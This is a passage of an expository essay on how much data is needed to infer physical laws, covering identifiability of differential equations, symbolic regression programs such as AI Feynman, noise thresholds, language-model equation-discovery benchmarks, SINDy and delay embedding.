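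This argument has some merit, but it relies on the prior rather than the frames. The one-line equation looks natural to someone who already knows special relativity, in which the speed of light is the same for every observer, but the video gives no evidence for that. A similar argument supports the inverse-square law. An influence that spreads evenly in three dimensions covers a sphere whose area grows as r², so its strength falls as 1/r². This is a good reason to prefer 1/r² to 1/r³, but not to prefer it to a constant force, because the frames show no change with distance.

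Some readers argue that Newtonian physics could not produce apples at all, since stable matter depends on quantum mechanics. A learner might then rule out any laws under which apples could not exist. This assumes that the picture shows a real apple, but the picture in titotal's post came from a computer animation. The argument is stronger if the learner can trust the camera, but it supports a theory of matter more directly than a theory of gravity.

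The critique therefore succeeds against the confident version of the falling-apple claim, but not against the more careful one that Yudkowsky made.

### One trajectory, many equations

Precision and background are not the only problems. Suppose a camera records one fall perfectly, with no rounding and no air. Let s be the distance the apple has fallen from rest, v its speed and s″ its acceleration. The obvious law is s″ = g. But an apple that starts from rest has v² = 2gs at every moment, so v² − 2gs is always zero. The same fall therefore also satisfies

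s″ = g + k(v² − 2gs)

for every value of k. No measurement of this fall, however precise, can rule out any of these laws.

A second apple can distinguish the two laws if someone throws it instead of dropping it. At a starting speed of 2 metres per second, v² − 2gs begins at 4 instead of 0. With k equal to 1 per metre, the rival law then predicts an initial acceleration of 13.8 metres per second squared, while the ordinary law predicts 9.8.

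Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, prove a general version of this. They consider laws that give a rate of change as a function F of some measured quantities. If another function H, of the same permitted kind, is zero everywhere in the data but nonzero somewhere else, then F + H fits the data exactly as well as F. If no such H exists, the law is unique. In the apple's case, H is k(v² − 2gs).

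Whether an H exists depends on which laws the learner considers. Scholl and colleagues give the example of a wave u = sin(x + t), where x is position and t is time. Its rate of change in time is uₜ, and its slope in space is uₓ. Among linear equations in u and uₓ, only uₜ = uₓ fits. If the learner also allows squares, then uₜ = uₓ + u² + uₓ² − 1 fits too, because sin² + cos² = 1 makes the extra terms cancel. If it allows every continuous function, the law is unique only when the data come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values. A learner with a narrower inductive bias can therefore manage with less varied data, provided that the true law is among those it considers.

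Preferring the simpler equation often settles such ties correctly, as it would for the apple, but not always. The Korteweg–De Vries equation describes waves in shallow water, and one of its solutions is a soliton, a single hump that keeps its shape and travels at a constant speed c. As Scholl and colleagues point out, this hump also satisfies uₜ = −c uₓ, which moves any shape along at speed c. This second equation is shorter, so a preference for simplicity would select it, even though it is the wrong law for water. Observing two humps of different heights would reveal the mistake, because under the Korteweg–De Vries equation the taller one travels faster.

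Varied starting conditions can thus be more useful than long recordings. In *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data*, Pan and Bölcskei (2026) prove this for linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of all the variables. Starting points in as many independent directions as there are variables are always enough to identify a linear system, while with fewer directions there are always two different systems that the data cannot distinguish. In a version of one of their examples, x grows at the rate x, and y grows at the rate ax + y. If x starts at zero, it stays at zero, so y grows in the same way whether a is 1 or 5, however long the recording.

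That result concerns the worst case, and most linear systems are easier to identify. Mathematicians had already proved that a single trajectory identifies almost every linear system if the observer sees all the variables without noise. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, show that the "almost every" result assumes that nearly every variable directly affects every other. In many real systems, most variables have no direct effect on each other.

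When links between variables are missing, several combinations of the variables are likely to stay constant along a trajectory. If two do, some mixture of them is always zero there, so adding any multiple of that mixture to the true law gives a different law that fits the trajectory equally well. Casolo and colleagues find that this ambiguity becomes much more likely once the share of missing links among n variables exceeds about 1 − ln(n)/n. For 1,690 variables this threshold is 99.6%, and a poplar gene network of that size lacks 99.7% of its possible links.

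They also tested two standard learning methods on simulated systems, keeping only results that reproduced the observed trajectory well. Even these results generally contained more mistakes about which variables affected which as the systems became sparser. The methods' inductive biases didn't prevent these mistakes.

Recording one process for longer may not help much either. *How much can one learn a partial differential equation from its solution?* (He, Zhao and Zhong, 2022) gives a formal counterpart to titotal's diminishing returns for processes such as the spread of heat, which smooth out fine detail. To within an error ε, all the snapshots of one such process are combinations of a small number of basic patterns, at most proportional to (log ε)². Reducing ε from a thousandth to a millionth raises this limit only fourfold, however many snapshots the observer takes. Waves that travel without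 smoothing can preserve far more of their initial detail, so their snapshots can be much more informative.

Noise can also hide the ambiguity. In *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations*, Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024) built tests that classify an equation as unique, not unique or impossible to judge. For linear equations, their test recognised unique cases until the noise level reached 10⁻¹, but it recognised ambiguous ones reliably only up to 10⁻⁵. The thresholds differ because an ambiguous case depends on some combination of measurements being exactly zero, and a little noise makes that combination look nonzero. A learner with ordinary data may therefore be unable to tell that its law is one of many that fit.

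### Conserved quantities and chaos

The expression v² − 2gs in the apple example is closely related to energy, which stays constant during a fall without air. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if a system has a conserved quantity, no single trajectory determines its law among all analytic ones, a very wide class of smooth functions. More trajectories do not remove the problem completely, because with two throws a rival law can contain one factor that vanishes on the first and another that vanishes on the second. But each extra throw makes the rival longer, so a learner that prefers short laws will soon reject it. Knowing a conservation law in advance can also restore uniqueness by excluding rivals that violate it.

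Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, are often easier to identify. A chaotic double pendulum moves through a much larger range of positions and speeds than a simple pendulum, which repeats the same motion. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that one trajectory is enough to determine the Lorenz system, a set of three equations derived from a model of air currents. In their simulations of a related system, learned models began to work on unfamiliar starting conditions at about the point where the motion became chaotic.

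The paper's subtitle, "Discovery Requires Chaos", is too strong. In one of the paper's own examples, a point spirals steadily inwards, and a single such spiral determines the law even though the motion is not chaotic. Friction can likewise allow a single trajectory of a pendulum to determine its law, because it prevents the pendulum from repeating the same motion.

Chaos helps a learner find the law but limits what it can do with it. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even an arbitrarily intelligent system could not make reliable long-range predictions of chaotic motion. If an initial error δ₀ grows as δ₀e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, it reaches an unacceptable size Δ after a time

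T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better measurements reduce δ₀, but T depends only logarithmically on δ₀. If errors double every day, a thousandfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by about ten days, and a millionfold improvement by about twenty.

Heninger and Johnson say that detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the same place do better. Better instruments and computers can extend this limit, but not indefinitely, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring the initial state with perfect precision.

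In simple chaotic systems, long-run statistics are predictable even when individual events are not, which is why a forecaster can give the average July rainfall without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence might find patterns in such systems that people have missed, but that it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

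## Finding formulas in tables of numbers

Even when the data determine a law, the learner has to find it. The oldest research on automating that search concerns the second level of recovery, finding an equation in given variables. The learner receives a table whose rows are observations and whose columns are quantities, such as mass or distance. It has to find a formula that calculates the last column from the others. Ordinary regression assumes the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the numbers in it. Symbolic regression also searches for the form.

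Patrick Langley and his colleagues began this work in the 1970s and 1980s with BACON, a series of programs that looked for simple laws in measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes the method as a search guided by rules of thumb, such as looking for constant ratios, products and differences. For example, let D be a planet's distance from the Sun and P its orbital period, both as multiples of the Earth's.

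| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D/P falls as D rises, so the search multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the search multiplies these too. The result, D³/P², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. Four rows are enough, largely because people had already chosen the two columns that mattered. King thinks BACON was important because it broke part of scientific discovery into explicit steps a machine could carry out, not because it rediscovered known laws.

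### Trees of symbols

Most programs for symbolic regression store a formula as a tree. The variables sit at the tips and the operations at the branching points (Roy, Dey and colleagues, 2025, *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-Induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests*). In the tree for Gm₁m₂/r², division is at the root. One branch below it multiplies G, m₁ and m₂, and the other multiplies r by itself.

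The number of possible trees grows very fast with the number of operations. With three variables and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 36 formulas with one operation, 864 with two, 25,920 with three and about 3 × 10¹⁵ with ten. Many of these are duplicates, such as x + y and y + x, but allowing sines, exponentials and adjustable constants adds far more formulas than removing the duplicates eliminates. This growth makes the search hard in practice, and Virgolin and Pissis's proof that the problem is NP-hard suggests that no fast method works every time.

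The usual approach is genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the 1990s. The program starts with a population of random formulas, measures how well each one fits the table, and uses the better ones to produce the next generation. Mutation changes part of one formula's tree, for example by turning 3x into 3 + x or by replacing a whole branch. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) names PySR as a modern program of this kind.

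Evolutionary search builds on partial successes, but formulas don't always provide them. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) points out that a formula can fit the data with little error yet have a completely different form from the true one, so the search may get stuck there. If the true law is a ratio, its numerator alone may fit the data badly, and the search may discard it before combining it with the right denominator.

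Longer formulas also make overfitting easier. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, lists needless growth among the field's long-standing problems. Many programs therefore return a Pareto front, the set of formulas that no other formula beats on both simplicity and accuracy. Picking one formula from the front requires an exchange rate between length and error. Udrescu and Tegmark's program minimises

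log₂ R + λ log₂(ε/10⁻¹⁵)

where R is the formula's position in a list of all the formulas tried, with the shortest first, and ε is its typical error (if this is above 10⁻¹⁵). The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the formula, and the second grows with the number needed to correct its errors. They set λ to the square root of the number of rows. With 100 rows, λ is 10, so a formula that cuts the error tenfold can be up to 10¹⁰ times further down the list and still win. With ten rows, it can be only about 1,500 times further down. The less data the program has, the more strongly it prefers short formulas.

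### AI Feynman and Newton's law

AI Feynman, the program that Udrescu and Tegmark built, tries to make the problem smaller before it searches. One of its hardest tests was a table of gravitational forces. Besides the force F, the table had nine columns: the constant G, two masses, and three coordinates for each body. The formula to find was

F = Gm₁m₂/[(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

The program begins with dimensional analysis, which uses the fact that both sides of an equation must have the same units. It looks for combinations of the columns in which the units cancel. Here it divides one mass by the other, divides the remaining five coordinates by x₁, and divides the force by Gm₁²/x₁². Six variables remain. Writing a for m₂/m₁ and b to f for the scaled coordinates, the scaled force is

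a/[(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²]

The program hasn't found this formula yet, but it can test for regularities in it. If the force depends on c and d only through their difference, adding the same amount to both should leave the force unchanged. The table is unlikely to contain two rows that differ only in this way, so the program trains a neural network on the table and uses it to estimate the force at any point. It accepts a symmetry if the change in the estimate is less than seven times the network's error. Here it finds two symmetries, so it replaces c and d with g = c − d, and e and f with h = e − f.

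Four variables are left, and the program tests whether the formula splits into separate factors. If a function of u and v is a product of a part in u and a part in v, then for any fixed values u₀ and v₀,

f(u, v) = f(u, v₀) f(u₀, v)/f(u₀, v₀)

The network's estimates pass this test when u is the mass ratio a and v stands for the other three variables together. This splits the problem into two smaller ones, finding the factor a and finding the factor 1/[(b − 1)² + g² + h²]. The reciprocal of the second factor is a polynomial, which the program can fit with standard algebra. The whole process took about 100 minutes.

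For most other equations, the last step is a brute-force search, which tries every valid string of symbols in order of length. This search is practical only because the earlier steps have removed most of the variables.

Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with a two-hour limit for each. It found all 100, while Eureqa, the best commercial program at the time, found 71. They had used these equations to tune AI Feynman, so they then chose 20 harder ones as a fairer test. AI Feynman found 18 and Eureqa found 3.

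The two failures show how the search grows. For the power that two orbiting bodies radiate as gravitational waves, the program missed a factorisation and was left with a string of 16 symbols, which brute force would have taken about two years to find. In the other failure, the remaining string would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe. Small changes, such as adding a symbol for squaring, would have made both strings much easier to find.

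The program also did worse on a set of arbitrary formulas unlikely to occur in nature, finding about two-thirds of them. Most of the formulas in this set lacked the symmetries and separate factors that it relies on. AI Feynman's success depends on its inductive bias towards the kind of formula that physicists write.

### Ten rows or a million

Udrescu and Tegmark then shrank the tables tenfold at a time until the program failed. In a separate test, they added random noise to the output column and increased it tenfold at a time. The smallest table the program could solve and the most noise it could tolerate varied greatly between equations.

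| Equation | Rows needed | Noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Photon energy, E = ħω | 10 | 1% |
| Electric force, F = q₁q₂/(4πεr²) | 10 | 1% |
| Ideal gas, P = nkT/V | 10 | 0.01% |
| Relativistic mass, m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²) | 10 | 0.01% |
| Distance between two points in a plane | 100 | 0.01% |
| Bell curve with variable centre and width | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Gravitational force, from coordinates | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

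Most of the 100 equations needed only ten rows, and about 40 could still be recovered with 1% noise. This supports at least part of Yudkowsky's intuition, since a program with no great intelligence can extract a law from a few numbers if they are the right ones.

The electric and gravitational forces both follow an inverse-square law. The table for the electric force had a column for the distance r, but the table for gravity had six coordinates instead, so the program had to discover that only the distance between the bodies matters. This required an accurate neural network, which in turn required a hundred thousand times as many rows and a thousandth of the noise. Much of the data and precision needed to learn the law of gravity was therefore needed to find one of its variables.

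These figures are the limits of one program, and others have improved on them. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports a version that is typically orders of magnitude more robust to noise than earlier methods.

### The noise that hides a formula from every method

Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, showed that there is a limit. If the noise exceeds a certain level, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. The argument uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a formula m after seeing the data is proportional to e^(−H), where H is the number of units of information needed to write down both the formula and the data. (The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) For N observations with random errors, and leaving out terms that are the same for every formula,

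H ≈ N ln(misfit) + ½(k + 1) ln N − ln p(m)

Here the misfit is the typical gap between the formula and the data, k is the number of adjustable constants in the formula, and p(m) is the formula's prior probability. A formula can have a low H because it fits the data well or because its prior probability is high.

The true formula always has a rival that is more plausible from the start, such as "y is constant". Suppose the noise has size s, and the true formula's values vary by a typical amount δ over the range of the data. The true formula misses the data by s, and the constant misses them by √(s² + δ²). When s is small, the constant fits far worse and loses. When s is large, the two misfits are nearly equal and the constant wins because it is simpler. The changeover comes at

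s = δ/√(e^(q/N) − 1), with q = 2Δ + (k − 1) ln N

where Δ is the extra information, in nats, needed to write down the true formula instead of the constant.

For a formula with three constants and a Δ of 20 nats, the threshold with 100 observations is 1.25 times δ, so the law can be recoverable even when the noise is larger than the variation the law explains. The threshold rises to 13 times δ with 10,000 observations and falls to about 0.11 times δ with ten, although the approximation is rough for so few. Enough data can overcome any fixed amount of noise, but when observations are few, they need to be precise.

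Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues generated noisy tables from known formulas and searched for the formula with the lowest H. For one formula with 100 observations, the true formula had the lowest H on every table when the noise was below about 0.6. Above that, other formulas had a lower H on some tables, and above 2 they did on nearly all of them. The threshold calculated from the constant alone was close to the observed one, but it is an upper bound, because another formula can reach a lower H than the true one at a lower noise level. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) adds that near the threshold, several quite different formulas describe the data about equally well.

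Far above the threshold, the chosen formula was wrong, but its predictions were about as good as the noise allowed because noise was then the main source of error. Predictions were noticeably worse than they could have been only near the threshold. Someone who checked only the predictions would not notice that the method had failed to find the law.

The limit depends on the prior, so "no method" needs a qualification. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues based their prior on how often each operation occurs in a collection of real equations. With ten observations, a learner whose background knowledge reduced Δ from 20 nats to 5 could tolerate about five times as much noise. Prior knowledge can therefore replace some data, but it doesn't remove the threshold.

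We can apply the same formula to the apple. Over its one-metre fall, the inverse-square law differs from constant acceleration by only about three parts in ten million. With 100 measurements of the acceleration at different heights, each would have to be accurate to about one part in ten million for the data alone to favour the inverse-square law over constant acceleration.

### Equations the model has already read

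Since about 2024, many researchers have used language models to propose formulas. The models' extensive background knowledge makes the older tests hard to interpret, because a model trained on Feynman's lectures may recognise an equation from its variable names.

In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, for formulas to fit the Feynman tables. Its error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which looks more like recall than a gradual search. They then built 239 problems that are harder to answer from memory. For 111 of them, they rearranged a known equation to solve for a different variable, so that a formula for a force might become one for a distance. They left out any that a language model could solve without the data. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. A chemical reaction rate, for example, might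 include the term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

The best method found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. For the invented equations, the best results were 28% in materials science, 25% in biology, 11% in chemistry and 10% in physics. Models given only the problem description, without data, found at most 7% of the rearranged equations and almost none of the invented ones.

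Many of the wrong formulas fitted very well. In materials science, one method using Llama came within 10% of the correct value at every test point on 88% of the problems, but it found the right form on only 4%. When Shojaee and colleagues tested formulas outside the range of the original data, every method's errors grew, and the methods that had found more of the true forms generally did better.

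The language models in that study are now old, but the benchmark is still difficult. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) compared several methods on it, using GPT-5 to judge whether each formula had the right form, and reported success rates below 10%.

Language models may be more useful for directing a search for formulas than for writing them. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plans the search and PySR carries it out. On the Feynman equations, 95.8% of the system's predictions were within 10% of the true value, compared with 92.2% for PySR alone and 89.2% for a method in which the language model wrote the formulas. That method also processed about 24 times as much text as the guided search. The guided search's advantage over PySR alone is small, and some of it could come from the language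 model's memory of the Feynman equations.

### Real data from current research

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested 14 language models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on 118 problems with real data from current research in six disciplines. Each problem had at least one published formula, and the models could write and run code before submitting their own. In one problem, about how crystals bend light, the models had data on 11 materials and had to find a formula that also worked for three others.

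On the scale for predictive accuracy, the best published formula scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. GPT-6 averaged 51.3, GPT-5.5 averaged 50.1, and the other models scored lower. On average, the top two models therefore predicted about as accurately as the best formulas published by specialists.

However, a formula that fitted the data better was not much more likely to be a better law. Huang and colleagues used the published papers to list scientific requirements for each problem. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one met more of the requirements in only 53.6% of cases (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula included a nonexistent resonance (a sharp peak in the strength of a reaction).

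In a separate test of memory, the 14 models were given only the names and descriptions of the variables and asked for the published formula. All of them could reproduce 11 of the 118 formulas, and none could reproduce any of another 46. The models beat the published formula in 12% of attempts on the 11 familiar problems and in 36% on the 46 unfamiliar ones. Memory of the published formula can't explain the successes on the unfamiliar problems. The gap may be partly because famous formulas leave less room for improvement.

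Some models also submitted formulas that scored well below the best ones they had tried. On the same scale, the best formula that GPT-5.4-mini tried during a run scored on average 14 points higher than the one it submitted. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 3 or 4 points.

### From Kepler to Newton in steps

Another recent approach builds a law in stages, as astronomers did. In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) gave their program real data on the solar system, planets around other stars, and pairs of stars that orbit each other. The columns were the two masses M and m, the distance R, the period T and the force F.

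From the solar system the program found that F = 4π²mR/T² and that T²/R³ is constant. The other systems required a more general version, because both bodies in a pair of stars move noticeably. The program found that the mass m had to be replaced by mM/(M + m), a quantity that physicists call the reduced mass, and that

(M + m)T²/R³ = 4π²/G

Substituting this into the general formula for the force eliminates T and gives F = GMm/R², which is Newton's law.

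The observations contributed less to this result than it might seem. Xia and Zhang calculated the force column from the motion using Newton's second law, so when the program found that F = 4π²mR/T², it recovered the calculation that had produced the column. They correctly argue that this calculation doesn't assume any particular law of gravity, and the dependence on distance does come from Kepler's third law. But astronomers usually work out the masses of paired stars from their orbits by assuming Newtonian gravity, so the mass column may already depend on the law the program was meant to find. Xia and Zhang accept that symbolic regression still can't discover concepts such as the nature of interactions, and suggest that creating new concepts automatically could matter more than finding formulas.

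### What the tables supply

In all the formula tests, someone has already done part of the learner's work, most importantly by choosing the columns. The Feynman tables list every quantity that appears in the answer and no others. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that each LLM-SRBench problem also comes with a short text describing the variables and the quantity to predict.

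The Feynman tables also cover conditions that no experimenter could arrange. Most inputs are drawn at random between 1 and 5, independently of each other, so every variable takes a wide range of values in every combination. Even the gravitational constant G changes from row to row, which makes it easy to see how the force depends on it. Such data rule out almost every rival law. Any noise affects only the output. A later collection, SRSD, uses physically realistic ranges, but its equations are also well known.

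AI Feynman solved 93 of the 100 equations even without using the variables' units for dimensional analysis, though it had to use its neural network much more often.

The choice of coordinates may matter more. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) reports that the program can recover the equation of Mars's orbit from Kepler's tables if researchers build suitable assumptions into it. The paper also says that symbolic regression still relies on experts to prepare the data, and especially to choose the coordinates. Bartlett and colleagues add that the methods scale poorly to many inputs because the number of possible formulas grows so quickly. Both problems apply to the webcam frame discussed earlier, which contains 921,600 numbers, none of which is the height of the apple.

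## Finding equations of motion in simulated and measured trajectories

The formula tests treated each row of a table as a separate observation. But most laws of physics describe change, so the natural evidence for them is a trajectory, a record of how something moves over time. Laws of motion are harder to find from such a record because they involve speeds and accelerations, while the record usually contains only positions.

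### SINDy and the damped oscillator

*Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), a widely used method for finding equations of motion in trajectories. SINDy assumes that each variable's rate of change is a sum of only a few simple terms. "Sparse" refers to this small number of terms, not to the amount of data.

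One of their examples is a damped oscillator with two variables:

dx/dt = −0.1x + 2y
dy/dt = −2x − 0.1y

The program receives only a list of x and y values over time. It first estimates the two rates of change at each moment and puts them in a table, dX/dt. It then builds a second table, Θ(X), with a column for each candidate term: 1, x, y, x², xy, y² and so on up to fifth powers. This library has 21 columns. The law becomes

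dX/dt = Θ(X)Ξ

where Ξ holds 42 unknown coefficients, one for each term in each of the two equations.

An ordinary least-squares fit would give nearly all 42 coefficients some nonzero value. SINDy sets every coefficient below a cutoff to zero, fits the remaining terms again, and repeats this until no more terms drop out. In the example, 38 coefficients disappear and four remain:

dx/dt = −0.1015x + 2.0027y
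dy/dt = −1.9990x − 0.0994y

Trying every combination of 21 terms would take about two million fits per equation, whereas the published code needs about ten rounds of fitting. The result depends on the cutoff, though, and a value of 0.2 would delete the two damping terms and leave an oscillator whose motion never dies out. Brunton and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoff by testing the resulting equations on data held back from the fit.

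The library matters at least as much, because SINDy can't find a term that the library lacks, but adding more terms can also cause failures. For a linear system with three variables, the method found the right equations when the library stopped at second or third powers. It could get them wrong when the library included fourth or fifth powers, because combinations of powers of decaying quantities can match other rates of decay.

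### Samples, noise and derivatives

The Lorenz system, the chaotic model of air currents mentioned earlier, was a harder test. Brunton and colleagues simulated it for 100 units of time in steps of 0.001, giving about 100,000 samples of three variables. From a library of 56 terms, SINDy picked the correct seven and found their coefficients to within 0.03%. It still found the right terms after they added noise with a typical size of about 3 (a variance of 10) to the rates of change. For comparison, the three rates at the starting point are 150, −15 and −128. As the noise grew further, SINDy began to choose wrong terms before its coefficients became very inaccurate.

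Adding noise to the rates is an easier test than using real data, because the errors in real measurements are in the positions, and calculating rates from positions amplifies them. Suppose each position has an error of 0.01 and the samples are 0.001 time units apart. The rate estimated from the positions just before and after a given moment is then wrong by about 0.01/(√2 × 0.001), or 7, and an acceleration estimated from three neighbouring positions is wrong by about 24,000. Sampling ten times as often would make the error in each estimated rate ten times larger.

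Smoothing the positions first helps. In another example, Brunton and colleagues added noise to the measurements themselves and smoothed the estimated rates. SINDy found the right terms, but some coefficients were off by almost 8%.

The weak form of SINDy avoids differentiating the data at all. The researcher chooses a weight w(t) that rises smoothly from zero and returns to zero over some stretch of the record, then multiplies both sides of the equation by w and integrates. Integration by parts gives

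∫ w (dx/dt) dt = −∫ (dw/dt) x dt

The right-hand side contains the positions but not their rates of change, and dw/dt is known exactly. With the same errors of 0.01, a stretch of 1,000 samples and w = sin²(πt), the weighted average rate is wrong by only about 0.0014. The library terms still contain noise, which limits the method. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes the weak form as averaging over small volumes and notes that researchers have used it to find models of fluids and plasmas.

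*Ensemble-SINDy* (Fasel, Kutz and colleagues, 2021) added a second protection. The program makes many new datasets by drawing rows at random from the original, with repeats allowed, so each contains about 63% of the original rows. It runs SINDy on each dataset and counts how often each term appears. A term that appears in 95 of 100 fits is probably real, while one that appears in 12 probably comes from noise. The program discards the rare terms and takes the mean or median of each remaining term's coefficients.

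Fasel and colleagues combined this with the weak form and recovered partial differential equations, which describe change in space as well as time, from data with more than twice as much noise as in any previously reported recovery. Their program runs in seconds, while comparable Bayesian methods can take hours.

They also applied a variant to a very small real dataset, the numbers of hare and lynx pelts collected each year from 1900 to 1920. These 21 pairs of numbers were enough for the program to arrive at the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey:

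dx/dt = αx − βxy
dy/dt = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of hares, y is the number of lynx, and the Greek letters are constants. The amount of data is close to that in the falling-apple claim, but the result is hard to check because nobody knows the true law for these animals and pelts are an indirect way to count them.

Building more physics into the search can also reduce the data it needs. *Symplectically Integrated Symbolic Regression of Hamiltonian Dynamical Systems* (2022) searches only for Hamiltonians, formulas for a system's total energy that determine its equations of motion. It used pendulum records of only 50 points each. After its program narrowed the forces between two bodies to those that depend on the distance between them, it learned the energy formula for two gravitating bodies faster than the one for a pendulum.

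### A wrong law from settled motion

The selection of data can matter more than its quantity, as Brunton and colleagues found with a simulated flow of fluid past a cylinder. Each snapshot contained 292,500 numbers. They compressed these into three variables: x and y for the swirls that form behind the cylinder, and z for the shift in the average flow. A known model of the flow is

dx/dt = μx − ωy + Axz
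dy/dt = ωx + μy + Ayz
dz/dt = −λ(z − x² − y²)

where μ, ω, A and λ are constants. No term multiplies more than two variables together, which matches the underlying equations of fluid motion. But once the flow has settled, z stays close to x² + y². The term Axz is then almost equal to Ax(x² + y²), which is cubic.

When the data included the period before the flow settled, SINDy found quadratic equations. When Brunton and colleagues left that period out, it found cubic equations instead, which failed to describe how the flow settles. Experts had struggled with the same ambiguity, and needed about 15 years to explain how a flow governed by quadratic equations could behave as if its law were cubic.

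This is a practical case of the identifiability problem, because z − x² − y² is nearly zero throughout the settled flow. A short record of the flow as it settled helped where more hours of settled flow would not have.

### Variables missing from the record

*Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) states that SINDy needs a record containing the right variables and a library of candidate terms rich enough to express the law. Real records often lack some of those variables. Delay embedding can sometimes make up for a missing variable by using earlier values of the recorded ones.

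Suppose a camera records the position of an undamped oscillator, x = cos t, but not its velocity, v = −sin t. A time τ earlier, the position was

x(t − τ) = x cos τ − v sin τ

The two positions therefore determine the velocity:

v = [x cos τ − x(t − τ)]/sin τ

Floris Takens proved a general version of this in 1981. If the full state of a system moves within a bounded, smooth space of d dimensions, then 2d + 1 equally spaced values of a single measured quantity are almost always enough to distinguish every state. Fewer often suffice. In this example, d is 1 for any one oscillation, and two values are enough instead of three.

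The theorem applies to noiseless measurements of systems that follow a fixed deterministic rule. The time τ between values also matters. If τ is half the oscillator's period, sin τ is zero and the earlier position adds no information. If τ is very short, the formula divides by a small number and amplifies measurement errors, by a factor of more than a hundred at τ = 0.01.

The measured quantity must also depend on the hidden variables in a way that distinguishes the states. In the Lorenz system, reversing the signs of x and y leaves the behaviour of z unchanged. A record of z alone therefore can't distinguish the original state from the reversed one, however many past values the learner uses, but a record of x can.

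Delay embedding recovers something equivalent to the full state, but not necessarily the variables a physicist would choose. For the oscillator, the next position follows exactly from the last two:

x(t + τ) = 2x(t) cos τ − x(t − τ)

This rule predicts perfectly without any term for velocity, force or a spring. A hidden quantity that never changes, such as the Earth's mass in a video of an apple, affects only the constants in such a rule. Delay embedding gives no reason to interpret one of those constants as the mass of an unseen planet.

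*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) reports a similar ambiguity. Its neural network learned from trajectories of an object moving under gravity from different starting distances. Two was the best number of internal variables, which is correct because distance and velocity determine the motion. But each variable was a mixture of distance and velocity. Any two different mixtures contain the same information, so learning to predict the trajectories does not require separating them. An earlier program, Sir Isaac, also found the right structure for planetary motion, but it determined its hidden variable only up to a power, so the square of a quantity would work as well as the quantity itself.

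### Conserved quantities from tracked pendulums

Data from real machines reflect friction and measurement error. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) used cameras to track infrared markers on moving equipment. They converted the pendulums' positions into angles, smoothed the records, and calculated velocities and accelerations.

| System | Tracked points |
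|---|---|
| One car on an air track, held by springs | 870 |
| Two cars joined by a spring | 495 |
| Pendulum | 556 |
| Double pendulum (one hanging from another) | 1,520 |

Schmidt and Lipson looked for expressions that stay constant as a system moves, such as its total energy. But infinitely many useless expressions also stay constant, such as sin²θ + cos²θ, which equals 1 for every angle θ. They therefore required a candidate to predict how fast one variable changes relative to another. If f(x, y) stays constant, its derivatives determine the ratio of the changes in x and y, which the program can compare with the data. The useless expressions have derivatives of zero, so they give no ratio to compare.

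The search itself used genetic programming, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine as building blocks. For the pendulum, it found that

ω² − 19.6 cos θ

stays constant, where ω is the angular velocity. This is conservation of energy for a pendulum one metre long, apart from a constant factor. Without sine and cosine, the program found ω² + 9.71θ² − 0.70θ⁴ instead, which is close to the same law for moderate angles.

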